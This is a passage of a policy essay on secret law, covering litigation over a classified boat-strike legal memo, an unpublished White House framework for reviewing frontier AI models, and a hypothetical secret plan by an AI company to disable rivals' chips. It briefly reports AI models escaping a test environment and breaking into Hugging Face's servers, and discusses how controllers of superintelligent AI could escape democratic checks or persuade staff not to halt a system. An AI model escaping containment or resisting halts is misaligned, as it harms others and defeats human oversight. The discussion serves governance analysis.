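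This was much better access than Congress had to Stellarwind or the telephone records. Members could read the legal argument itself, and staff could help them assess it. But they read it about two months into the campaign, too late to influence the decision to begin.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that many Republicans said after the briefings that officials had answered their questions, while Democrats said they were troubled. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, told the Senate that the memo misquoted documents from the founding era and gave an unconstitutional account of when a president may start a war alone. Another senator called the memo "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

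Kaine could therefore say more in public than Ron Wyden and Mark Udall could about the telephone records. But voters still can't check whether Kaine is right about the misquotation, or whether the Republicans had good reason to be satisfied. They have to choose which politician to trust about a legal argument that, as far as anyone has shown, contains few operational secrets.

### Protection for the people who act

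In November 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that, according to the memo, military personnel who took part in the strikes would not be exposed to prosecution. Himes said that if an OLC opinion declares an option legitimate and promises protection to anyone who carries it out, that "feels sufficient to tick the box for military officers".

OLC cannot grant immunity the way Congress did for the telephone companies. Its opinions protect people indirectly, by giving them legal defenses and making prosecutors reluctant to charge them, which is how the interrogation opinions became a "golden shield". Executive Functions predicts that even a future Justice Department that ignored the custom of not prosecuting officials from earlier administrations would struggle to convict anyone who had relied on an OLC opinion.

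The secrecy makes this protection less certain, because the entrapment by estoppel defense covers only people who relied on official advice. The Defense Department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, swore that only some senior officials and commanders, or their lawyers, had been able to see the department's copy. Someone flying a drone would presumably rely on a superior's assurance that lawyers had approved the strike, much as the telephone companies relied on the NSA's letters. The people who carried out the September 2 strikes could not have relied on the memo, only on whatever they had been told about OLC's earlier advice.

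Some officers reportedly wanted more reassurance. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by relatives of men killed in an October 2025 strike, alleges that officers had consulted private lawyers about their criminal liability. Officers with doubts can also raise them with superiors, but Himes pointed out that the chain of command soon leads to the people who issued the opinion.

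An approval that gives people legal protection makes them more willing to act, which may be its main practical effect. That can be useful, since a soldier should not have to master the law of war before obeying a lawful order. But the memo may remove one of the few remaining restraints on the campaign, and the public cannot tell whether its advice to the soldiers was good.

### When advice becomes law

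The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, subject to exemptions. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the memo on October 15, 2025, and sued on December 9. The government withheld all of it, arguing that it was classified, protected by the National Security Act, and privileged. *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the two sides moved closer on two of the exemptions, which might have allowed a redacted release. Judge Engelmayer focused on the exemption for privileged documents because it could justify withholding every page.

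The government claimed three privileges. The deliberative process privilege protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and the people they advise. The presidential communications privilege protects communications that presidents or their close advisers seek or receive while the president is making a decision.

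On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer rejected the deliberative process and attorney-client claims because the memo had become "working law". Under this doctrine, an agency that applies a set of rules cannot keep them secret by calling them something else.

Suppose a city attorney advises the mayor in a private memo that tow trucks may remove cars from driveways during street fairs. The memo can stay private while the mayor considers it. But if the towing department then tells its drivers to follow the memo and cites it whenever residents complain, the memo has become the city's towing rule, and residents are entitled to read it.

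U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argued that legal advice was "only one of many inputs" into the decision to use force. This is true of the decision to begin the campaign, since a president can decline to do something lawful, but it is less persuasive about how the military has conducted the strikes since then. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified about commanders who "rigorously follow" the memo's guidance. *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Engelmayer found the Defense Department had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy" and the White House had presented it similarly.

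### The privilege that might still cover everything

The working law finding did not settle the case because Engelmayer also held that the presidential communications privilege had covered the memo when OLC wrote it and might still protect all of it. The government had argued at a June 2026 hearing that this privilege applies even to records containing binding agency law, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*.

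In Engelmayer's view, though, the government can lose the privilege by sharing a document outside the president's circle of advisers for a purpose other than helping the president decide. Matthews had sworn that only people with a "need to know" could see the Defense Department's copy. The judge answered that a commander does not become a presidential adviser by needing to know the limits of his own authority. He ordered the government to give him, for private review, the memo and a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, with dates and reasons.

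The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order for the list. It argued that sharing a document within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that making it submit the list would violate the separation of powers. On October 27, after the government had given him the memo, Engelmayer called each argument "baseless" and refused. He said his order had offered the government an easy way to win if its account of the memo's limited circulation was true.

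On November 10 the government filed a second declaration from Watzel and another brief. The judge issued an order about the declaration on November 17, and the government responded the next day. The ACLU's list of filings shows no decision yet on whether the public may read the memo.

When a memo has become law, this privilege has the odd effect of strengthening the government's case if fewer people have read the rules it is applying. Engelmayer noted that a commander can follow the memo's conclusions without seeing it, so the government could in principle run a whole campaign under a document that almost nobody in the campaign has read.

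The government has a serious argument for confidentiality. Watzel warns that if officials expect courts to publish OLC's advice, they may ask for less of it or ask for it orally. Everyone would be worse off if presidents stopped consulting lawyers before using force. The argument is strongest for advice about options the president rejected, and weakest for advice that officials later cite as their authority to kill people. OLC has published comparable opinions, including one on the 2018 airstrikes in Syria. According to Just Security, the administration released OLC's memo on the Venezuela raid almost immediately. In 2014 a federal appeals court ordered the release of a redacted OLC memo on the drone killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, after officials had defended its reasoning in public.

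The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) concludes that executive privilege can cover confidential communications with advisers outside the government if they relate to an official presidential decision and involve or reflect communications with the president or the president's direct advisers. If a company executive privately advised a president about a technology, the government could therefore treat those conversations as privileged.

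### The six questions

No one disputes that Trump and Hegseth approved the strikes, but the legal permission came from unelected lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whom most people could not name. The strikes are public knowledge, so the campaign is far more open than the CIA's covert action in Venezuela. The memo is now only a shallow secret, because the public knows it exists, but its contents remain hidden from the people in whose name the military is acting.

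When Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act, it decided in public what the government may withhold. Citizens have therefore accepted that officials may keep some advice confidential and some facts classified. The working law doctrine reflects a judgment that citizens have not accepted secret rules, which is close to Kutz's objection to secret law. If the presidential privilege still covers the memo, a president could keep rules secret by having White House lawyers request them.

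The plaintiffs say no statute authorizes the strikes, and the administration says it does not need Congress's approval. Congress's silence would be better evidence of acquiescence here than in the surveillance cases, because members know both what the military is doing and what power the president claims. But constituents cannot judge whether their representatives were right to accept that claim.

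The president could end the campaign and OLC could withdraw the memo, as it disowned one of John Yoo's arguments in 2009, but the deaths cannot be reversed. The campaign is much smaller than a world-altering project, but if the legal theory is as broad as the senator said, a later president could use it elsewhere.

Disclosure of the strikes led to lawsuits and hearings, but the military continued to attack boats while the parties argued over the memo. The reported death toll rose from 185 in late April 2026 to 234 by the September ruling.

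## The unpublished White House framework for frontier AI models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order is public, but the rules for carrying it out are in a framework that is not. Officials finished the framework by the end of July and showed it only to selected companies. This differs from the boat strikes, where the government announced what it was doing but hid its legal reasoning.

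### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order gave agencies 60 days to produce two things, one of which was "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, such as their ability to find weaknesses in software. The process also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

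The other was "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to the model "for a period of up to 30 days" before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can use the model to better defend critical infrastructure. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than news reports suggest when they describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, as they often do.

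The order adds that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for compelling a company, but the clause doesn't stop them from using other laws.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a directive, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework. Within ninety minutes, the public worldwide had lost access to two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on an export-control power that it had never used to restrict access to an AI model. "Trusted partners," whom the government has not named, were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Protect Democracy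 also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to customers the government had vetted.

A developer who receives a voluntary request therefore knows what might happen if it refuses. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how extensive a system it creates for reviewing models before release. Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Few people who read about that would object to testing such models before release.

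### Finished but not published

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been "complete by the deadline". The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework itself was not. To explain why it wasn't published, the official said that even when documents aren't classified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

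The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they agreed to the arrangement. Some of the contents leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run.

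Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". McGuire objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the public could not judge whether the benchmarks were good or see who had helped shape the framework. Smaller and open-source developers also had a commercial complaint. Although a few small companies attended the August meeting, Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that the administration had generally left such companies out of its discussions.

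Twenty-eight groups from the left and right asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security or confidentiality, but argued that it had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was trying to write its own AI rules. The groups were asking for roughly what Thompson called second-order publicity.

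Officials said little in defense of the secrecy that summer, but there is a reasonable case for part of it. A developer who knows the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Foreign hackers could use a published list of trusted partners to identify companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool. These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the partners' names, but weaker reasons to hide how a company applies, how officials choose partners, or which law authorizes the framework.

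### What the government withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It stressed that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records were:

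- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, with discussion of legal authority involving OLC
- 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release

The government now claimed that the framework was exempt on national security grounds, among others. That exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August the official had called the framework unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision. Officials may also have decided that the text reveals something about the benchmarks. A judge would have to determine which of these happened. By November 6,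 the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims.

The May draft is the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework. OLC discussed it before Trump signed the order and two months before the framework existed. Perhaps nobody thought a voluntary program needed more analysis. The first message about trusted partners is dated June 25, so officials were deciding who could use a model five weeks before they finished the rules.

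The government also claimed the privileges it had invoked for the boat strikes memo. If agencies are following the framework, Judge Engelmayer's reasoning about working law might defeat some of those claims, but it would not defeat a valid claim that the framework is classified.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration dealt with the industry more openly on September 29, when Trump and six technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord, which Trump posted on social media that night. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally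 binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort.

*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an executive order signed the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

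According to a November report, staff at the federal AI testing center were answering informally to the White House. Informal supervision is harder to examine than a withheld document, because there may be no document to ask for.

| | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published |
| Benchmarks and threshold | Classified |
| The framework | Withheld, though parts leaked |
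| Names of trusted partners | Withheld |
| Legal advice on the framework | Withheld |
| September order and accord | Published |
| Super Intelligence Force | Publicly announced |

Anyone can read the accord and complain if a company ignores it, but citizens cannot enforce it and Congress did not vote on it. The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. The accord covers how companies check themselves, so publishing it did not reveal how the government reviews their models.

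### "All lawful purposes"

Secret rules matter differently when the government is an AI company's customer. Early in 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June presidential memorandum about AI in national security.

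The phrase sounds like a limit, and in one respect it is a democratic limit, because elected officials and the law determine what the military may do, and a software company has no obvious right to overrule them. The White House fact sheet describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". But this chain gives the people control only if they can find out what officials think the law allows.

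If a company lets the government use its AI model for any lawful purpose, and government lawyers decide what is lawful in secret memos, the company has agreed to whatever the memos allow. Stellarwind relied on similar memos. Under such a clause in 2002, the NSA could have used an AI model to search Americans' phone records, and officials could have truthfully told the company that government lawyers considered the search lawful. The company would have been relying on an opinion it couldn't read, as the telephone companies did when they accepted the government's assurance letters.

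OpenAI anticipated part of this problem and publicly listed three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and involve employees with security clearances. The contract referred to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at the time, so that later changes to those laws would not loosen the limits. After criticism, the company announced additional wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

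The technical safeguards are probably the most useful against a secret legal interpretation, because a safety system can block a request whatever a lawyer has written about it. Tying the contract to current law helps less, because the government can secretly reinterpret a law without changing its wording, as it did when it read "relevant" in Section 215 to cover nearly every call. The ban on mass surveillance is clearer than the word "lawful", but the company and the government could still disagree about whether collecting call records counts. A cleared employee who noticed a violation could raise it inside the company or the government but, like Senator Wyden, could not tell the public.

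A company may also find it hard to withdraw. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. In the fact sheet, the White House promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, which again leaves open who interprets the law.

Disagreeing with the government can harm a company. After Anthropic insisted on its own limits, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic knew about the label, so it could challenge it in court, and on August 28 a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

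### The six questions

There is no public evidence that Trump or anyone else in the government has secretly approved a world-altering AI project. The framework is for reviewing models that companies have already decided to build, and a completed review does not mean that the president has endorsed the model. Proposals for a government-led AI project are a separate matter. The order is public but its rules are unpublished, a much milder kind of secrecy than the Manhattan Project's.

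Trump approved the review program openly, and the order names the offices responsible for it, but the public does not know which officials cleared particular partners, or on what grounds. Only executive officials and the companies under review knew the rules. According to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen them by September. Covert action law would at least have required notice to the Gang of Eight.

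Congress nevertheless had to decide whether to extend legal protection for a program it could not examine, much as many of its members had once renewed section 215. In July the White House had launched GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses, without naming its participants or publishing their terms. Companies that share such information rely on protections from lawsuits, and those protections were due to expire on September 30. An official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

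The benchmarks are a shallow secret, because the order publicly announced that they would be secret. But the president announced this rule without a vote in Congress, and the order did not provide for keeping the framework secret as well.

No official has publicly named a statute that authorizes the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that there is no legal authority of any kind, but the group can't know that while the legal advice is secret. The government may not need a statute to accept a company's invitation to test a product, but it does need one to force the company to wait. Whether the framework needs a statute therefore depends largely on how voluntary the reviews are.

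The government could publish or abandon the framework at any time. It can also have a closed model withdrawn, as it showed in June, although withdrawal can't undo what people have already done with the model. Nobody can recall an open model once enough people have copied it. If the leaks are accurate, the framework leaves out open models, whose release is the hardest to reverse.

Disclosure has so far been partial and mostly involuntary. The leaks gave critics enough information to ask better questions, and the secrecy led to a lawsuit and an unusually broad coalition. The lawsuit produced the list of withheld records, but not the seven pages.

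## A private AI project with a secret presidential approval

Some people who work on AI expect that a company or a government will soon build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Some of them also want whoever builds it first to use it to protect the world from less careful developers. They mostly argue about whether such a plan would work, but anyone who proposes one also makes assumptions about who has to know about it and agree to it.

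### What the proposals assume about Congress and secrecy

A pivotal act is a single large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In one version, the first team to build a safe AI system uses it to force every rival project to stop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his argument that milder measures would not keep another developer from destroying the world a few months later. This reasoning gives the team a motive to act quickly and alone, and it leaves no obvious role for a legislature.

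Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. A company with this plan would need to hire people willing to break into other companies' systems, and those employees would come to distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Rivals would hear of the plan from employees who changed jobs, and would race to finish first out of fear. Critch agreed that humanity might need a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but thought AI developers were the wrong people to plan it. Developers could instead show neutral, influential outsiders what their systems can do, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology.

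Critch instead proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. Yudkowsky replied that the idea was too vague to judge, and asked who would run the machinery for disabling computers and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. Those are fair questions, since many governments acting together can also be frightening. But a process that needs many institutions gives each one a chance to refuse.

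Other writers want the government in charge. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and the core researchers to move to a secure site. He also expected Congress to be involved, because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances. He wrote that the government probably shouldn't keep the project secret from Congress as it did the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

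For *America's Superintelligence Project*, which was published with some passages blacked out, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how such a project could succeed or fail. They concluded that any major government funding would need Congress's "buy-in". They wanted funding that would not expire each year, though they acknowledged that this would reduce Congress's control. They also wanted the project's leaders to answer to elected representatives, but thought that only a small group could know about its major decisions.

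*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes safeguards in case it does. The main one is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or block the training of larger models. One template for the board is an existing nuclear safety agency with up to five members. The president appoints the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

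None of these three proposals for a government project relies on a president's secret signature alone. All three assume that Congress will know, partly because it will have to pay. A private company may not need Congress's money. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of Congress's annual appropriations outside mandatory programs such as Social Security. With enough investors, a company and a president could start a project that Roosevelt could not have paid for.

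### One project under five kinds of approval

Suppose an AI system does most of a company's research. The company plans to let the system improve itself for six months and then use it to disable the chips of every rival AI project, in the United States and abroad. Afterwards, only this company would have such a system. Its executives believe that a careless rival would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and they may be right.

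In the first version, the president reads a briefing that the company wrote, asks some questions, and signs a classified letter of approval. The approval has some value, because an elected official with wider responsibilities than the company's has considered the plan and could have refused. But nobody who would oppose the plan has heard of it. Breaking into American companies' computers is ordinarily a crime, even with the letter. If the government is behind the attacks abroad, they are probably covert action, which the president must report to Congress.

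In the second version, the president also tells the Gang of Eight. Half of them will usually belong to the other party, and one might ask whether anyone outside the company has tested the system. They could try to change the president's mind before anything irreversible happens. But they can't consult independent experts. And unlike the congressional leaders who learned of the atomic bomb in 1944, they can't withhold funding, because the company is spending its investors' money.

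In the third version, a closed court also approves the plan. The FISA court deals with surveillance, so in this version Congress has openly created a special court to decide whether classified AI projects are legal, without authorizing any particular kind of project. The company now needs approval from a judge who does not work for the president and can refuse. The judge could also set conditions, as Judge Walton did for the telephone records. But like Walton, the judge hears only one side. And a ruling that the plan is legal does not mean anyone has decided on the country's behalf to carry it out.

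In the fourth version, Congress debates for months and passes a public statute. The statute lets the president license one developer to disable AI projects, foreign or domestic, that a board finds likely to cause a catastrophe. The targets, methods and date stay secret. As Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, the board needs a simple majority for minor, reversible decisions and a supermajority for those that may be permanent. An inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read redacted versions of the reports.

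This statute gives the company much more democratic legitimacy than the judge or the eight leaders could. They made it more likely that somebody would notice a mistake, but here the citizens' institutions have decided that a project of this kind may happen. Voters know who can order it and can campaign to repeal the law. The president is also in Jackson's strongest category, provided the statute's words plainly cover the plan. But the public still has no way to judge this particular use of the law before it happens. The board's role is also limited, because Hastings-Woodhouse would have it assess whether a system is technically safe and leave the strategic use of AI to other officials. The board could therefore correctly find that the system will follow the company's instructions, without considering whether the company should be giving them.

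In the fifth version, Congress debates this company's plan by name. It publishes independent test results, decides who will control the system afterwards, and votes for the plan after an election in which candidates argued about it. The decision is then as democratic as most large national decisions, but it could still be a terrible one. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe) for models much more advanced than today's. The people abroad whose computers will stop working also had no vote. The research group Forethought has explored international projects in which member countries would share the voting, which would help with that problem. Every rival will also have had months to prepare by the time Congress votes.

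### The case that the president's approval is enough

There is good reason to prefer a company with a secret presidential letter to a company without one. Without the letter, the company's executives decide by themselves, which Aschenbrenner compares to giving a chief executive command of the nuclear arsenal. A president has at least won a national election, and Congress can impeach a president who abuses the office. But Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence because of its laws, courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders. A company with a secret letter has the president's agreement but hardly any of these safeguards.

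The defender may also point out that Congress has already delegated wide powers to presidents. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the act might let a president keep AI chips from every other developer, although experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. If a president could lawfully do that, disabling the chips rivals already have might seem like a small further step. But rivals who are openly denied chips can sue, and Congress can amend the law if it dislikes the result. If the chips are disabled secretly, neither rivals nor Congress can respond this way, because they don't know who is responsible. The president would also be delegating power to a private company, and can't delegate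 more than the office has.

The defender's best argument is probably that the situation is an emergency. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who must decide whether to delay training a system for three months because its safety tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current one. Congress is not built to make decisions like this. Someone in the company might also say that no institution in the world is competent to manage this danger, so the decision falls to whoever is there when the danger arrives.

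Urgency is a better reason for letting one person stop a project than for letting one person start it, because an unnecessary halt wastes time but an unnecessary attack on the world's computers could do permanent harm. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt to training, and would let even junior technical staff trigger a short one, but would require a board supermajority to move past major checkpoints. The company in the example has also been planning for at least six months, long enough to tell more people than the president. If a rival were hours from disaster, the company might be right to act anyway, but that would be a reason to forgive it afterwards.

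The defender can also argue that people would agree to the project if anyone could safely ask them, since almost nobody wants to die because a distant laboratory was careless. This shows that people share the aim, but they may not accept the method. Critch and Yudkowsky both think that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about whether a developer should plan to shut down its rivals. Since people this worried about the risk disagree about the method, it would be strange to assume that the public agrees on it.

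People would also want to know how much risk the company was taking on their behalf. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It warns that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of ten percent or more of losing control of a system if the alternative was falling behind. A citizen who would accept Compton's odds could reasonably refuse a ten percent risk.

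Finally, the president could promise to tell Congress later and ask it to ratify the plan. This could work well if the company divided the project into stages. The president might approve six months of research in secret, then ask Congress before the company let the system access anyone else's computers. Congress could still refuse the important part. But the company would have to be willing to stop, and after six months it would have a very powerful system and a strong belief that it must not wait.

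### The case that the company only borrows the state's name

Critics of the letter argue that voters can't reward or punish a decision they have never heard of. A defender can answer that voters don't hear about most covert actions either. But a public law governs covert actions, and no public law gives voters notice that a president may let a company disable its competitors. The defender might say that voters can punish the president's party at the next election, once the facts are out, but by then the company would already be the only one with a superintelligent system.

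Critics also doubt that the president understood what the company was asking. Harris and Harris repeatedly heard that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government learns, and that many technical researchers want to share their concerns with officials but their employers forbid it. The engineer who asked the company's lawyer about the letter might know of a failed safety test that nobody told the president about. A driver who approves an expensive repair because the garage says the brakes are failing has really approved it, but the approval is poor evidence that the brakes needed work, because the garage made the diagnosis and will collect the money.

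Presidents depend on experts, though, and Roosevelt could not have checked the physics of the atomic bomb himself. Government scientists could test the company's system, and officials could talk to its researchers directly, as Harris and Harris recommend. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team that only estimates risk and takes no part in managing the project, and a protected channel for employees who disagree. Safeguards like these would address much of the critics' argument. But each one requires telling more people, so the president couldn't use them while keeping the plan between the White House and the company.

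Another worry is that the president might gain personally. The gain could be money, if the president's family owned shares in the company, credit for saving the world just before an election, or access to the system. The defender can fairly reply that presidents benefit from most of their successes, and nobody thinks winning a war is illegitimate because it makes the president popular. But a personal interest, even if it doesn't prove a bad motive, is a reason to have someone else check the decision, and the secrecy excludes most of the people who could.

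The critics' last argument is that nobody can meaningfully ratify an irreversible act. The restaurant owner whose manager opened her rare wine could at least fire him. Congress may not have even that much power over the company after its plan succeeds. Harris and Harris warn that the people who control a superintelligent system could use it to escape democratic limits, including by deceiving or persuading others into believing that they are doing the right thing. Even a sincere vote of thanks would be hard to trust, because Congress would be voting while the company had the most persuasive system in the world, and perhaps while the country depended on that system for its defense.

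A defender can point out that inaction may be irreversible too. If the president refuses and a rival's system kills everyone, no later Congress can correct that mistake. Irreversibility therefore cannot settle whether the president should approve the plan. It does make approval beforehand more important, because approval afterwards may be useless. Congress would still have decisions to make, such as who controls the system, who shares the profits, and whether the company must pay the people it harmed. It could make them legitimately if it was still able to refuse the company what it wanted.

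### A few officials and a few developers

People who try to seize a country illegally have usually needed soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and one reason such attempts fail is that any of these people can refuse. Superintelligent AI might make their help unnecessary. Aschenbrenner thought the head of a private AI company might become able to overthrow the U.S. government without employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of the company's staff.

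Harris and Harris have the same fear about officials. They think one person at a computer could launch cyberattacks that cripple a country, or automated campaigns of persuasion, without anyone else approving or even knowing. A political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, although nobody intended that when making the appointment. They conclude that a project needs checks from the beginning, because too much concentration of power "isn't something that can be fixed after the fact".

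A threat of mass resignation, like the one that changed Stellarwind in 2004, would have less effect on a project in which AI agents did most of the work, because fewer people could slow it down by quitting.

A secret agreement between a president and a company also weakens the check that each normally has on the other. If the company's executives tried to seize power alone, the president could send federal agents to stop them. If the president tried it alone, the company could refuse to help and tell the press. Once they share a secret that could ruin them both, each has a reason to protect the other. This is a danger even if neither was planning a coup when the president signed the letter. The president might approve the project for good reasons and discover months later how useful the system would be against political opponents.

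Some safeguards would help even inside a secret project. Harris and Harris suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, checking the instructions people give the system, and not letting anyone consult a highly persuasive system alone. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the person who carries out emergency halts away from the model, so that it could not talk that person out of halting it. But if only the president and the company know about the project, only they can tell whether anyone is following these rules.

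Having more than one AI project is another safeguard. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says it is very unclear whether merging Western projects into one would be good overall, but its tentative guess is that the merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. The company's plan would concentrate power further by disabling all other projects. Harris and Harris give the main counterargument, that a system controlled by the Chinese government would have no democratic checks. That is a strong reason to care who builds superintelligence first, but it does little to justify leaving those checks out of an American project.

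### Whether disclosure would start a race or an attack

The company's lawyer might tell the engineer that none of this matters, because publishing the plan would be a disaster. Rivals would rush to finish before the company could disable them, and China might attack the company's data centers.

The danger of an attack is real. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any major power to act if a rival were building a system that could dominate it or escape control. The threatened power would start with spying, then secretly sabotage the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centers or power plants, and perhaps eventually use missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

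But secrecy may not prevent any of this. Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed a national superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide from foreign governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find it. Harris and Harris also believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than the U.S. government does. If they are all right, secrecy would mainly hide the plan from Americans.

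This reply has a weakness, because a foreign government could see a data center without knowing what it is for. A company that already runs huge commercial data centers could start the plan in one of them, and the electricity bill would look much the same. Spies might not find out the purpose, so disclosure could give a foreign government information it lacked, including the date by which it would have to act.

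Secrecy also has dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumors alone can make a government fear that its rival is about to take a terrible risk. They recommend that rivals let each other inspect data centers, to prevent attacks on those that only run consumer services. An attack is also more likely if the company's plan leaks than if it never had one. This was part of Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act at all.

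The race objection is therefore much stronger against publishing the operation than against publishing the rules. A foreign government would learn from the statute in the fourth version only that American law allows such an attack, though that could frighten it. But Congress could consider that danger before passing the law and decide the law was not worth having. It can't weigh the risk of provoking China if the president and the company have privately accepted that risk for everyone.

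People also fear disclosure partly because Congress might disagree with them. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, told Harris and Harris that if legislators knew how compromised one AI company might be, many would want to "shut this all down". He meant moving the most dangerous work out of insecure companies. That decision could be good or bad, but the chance that legislators would make it is no reason to keep the information from them.
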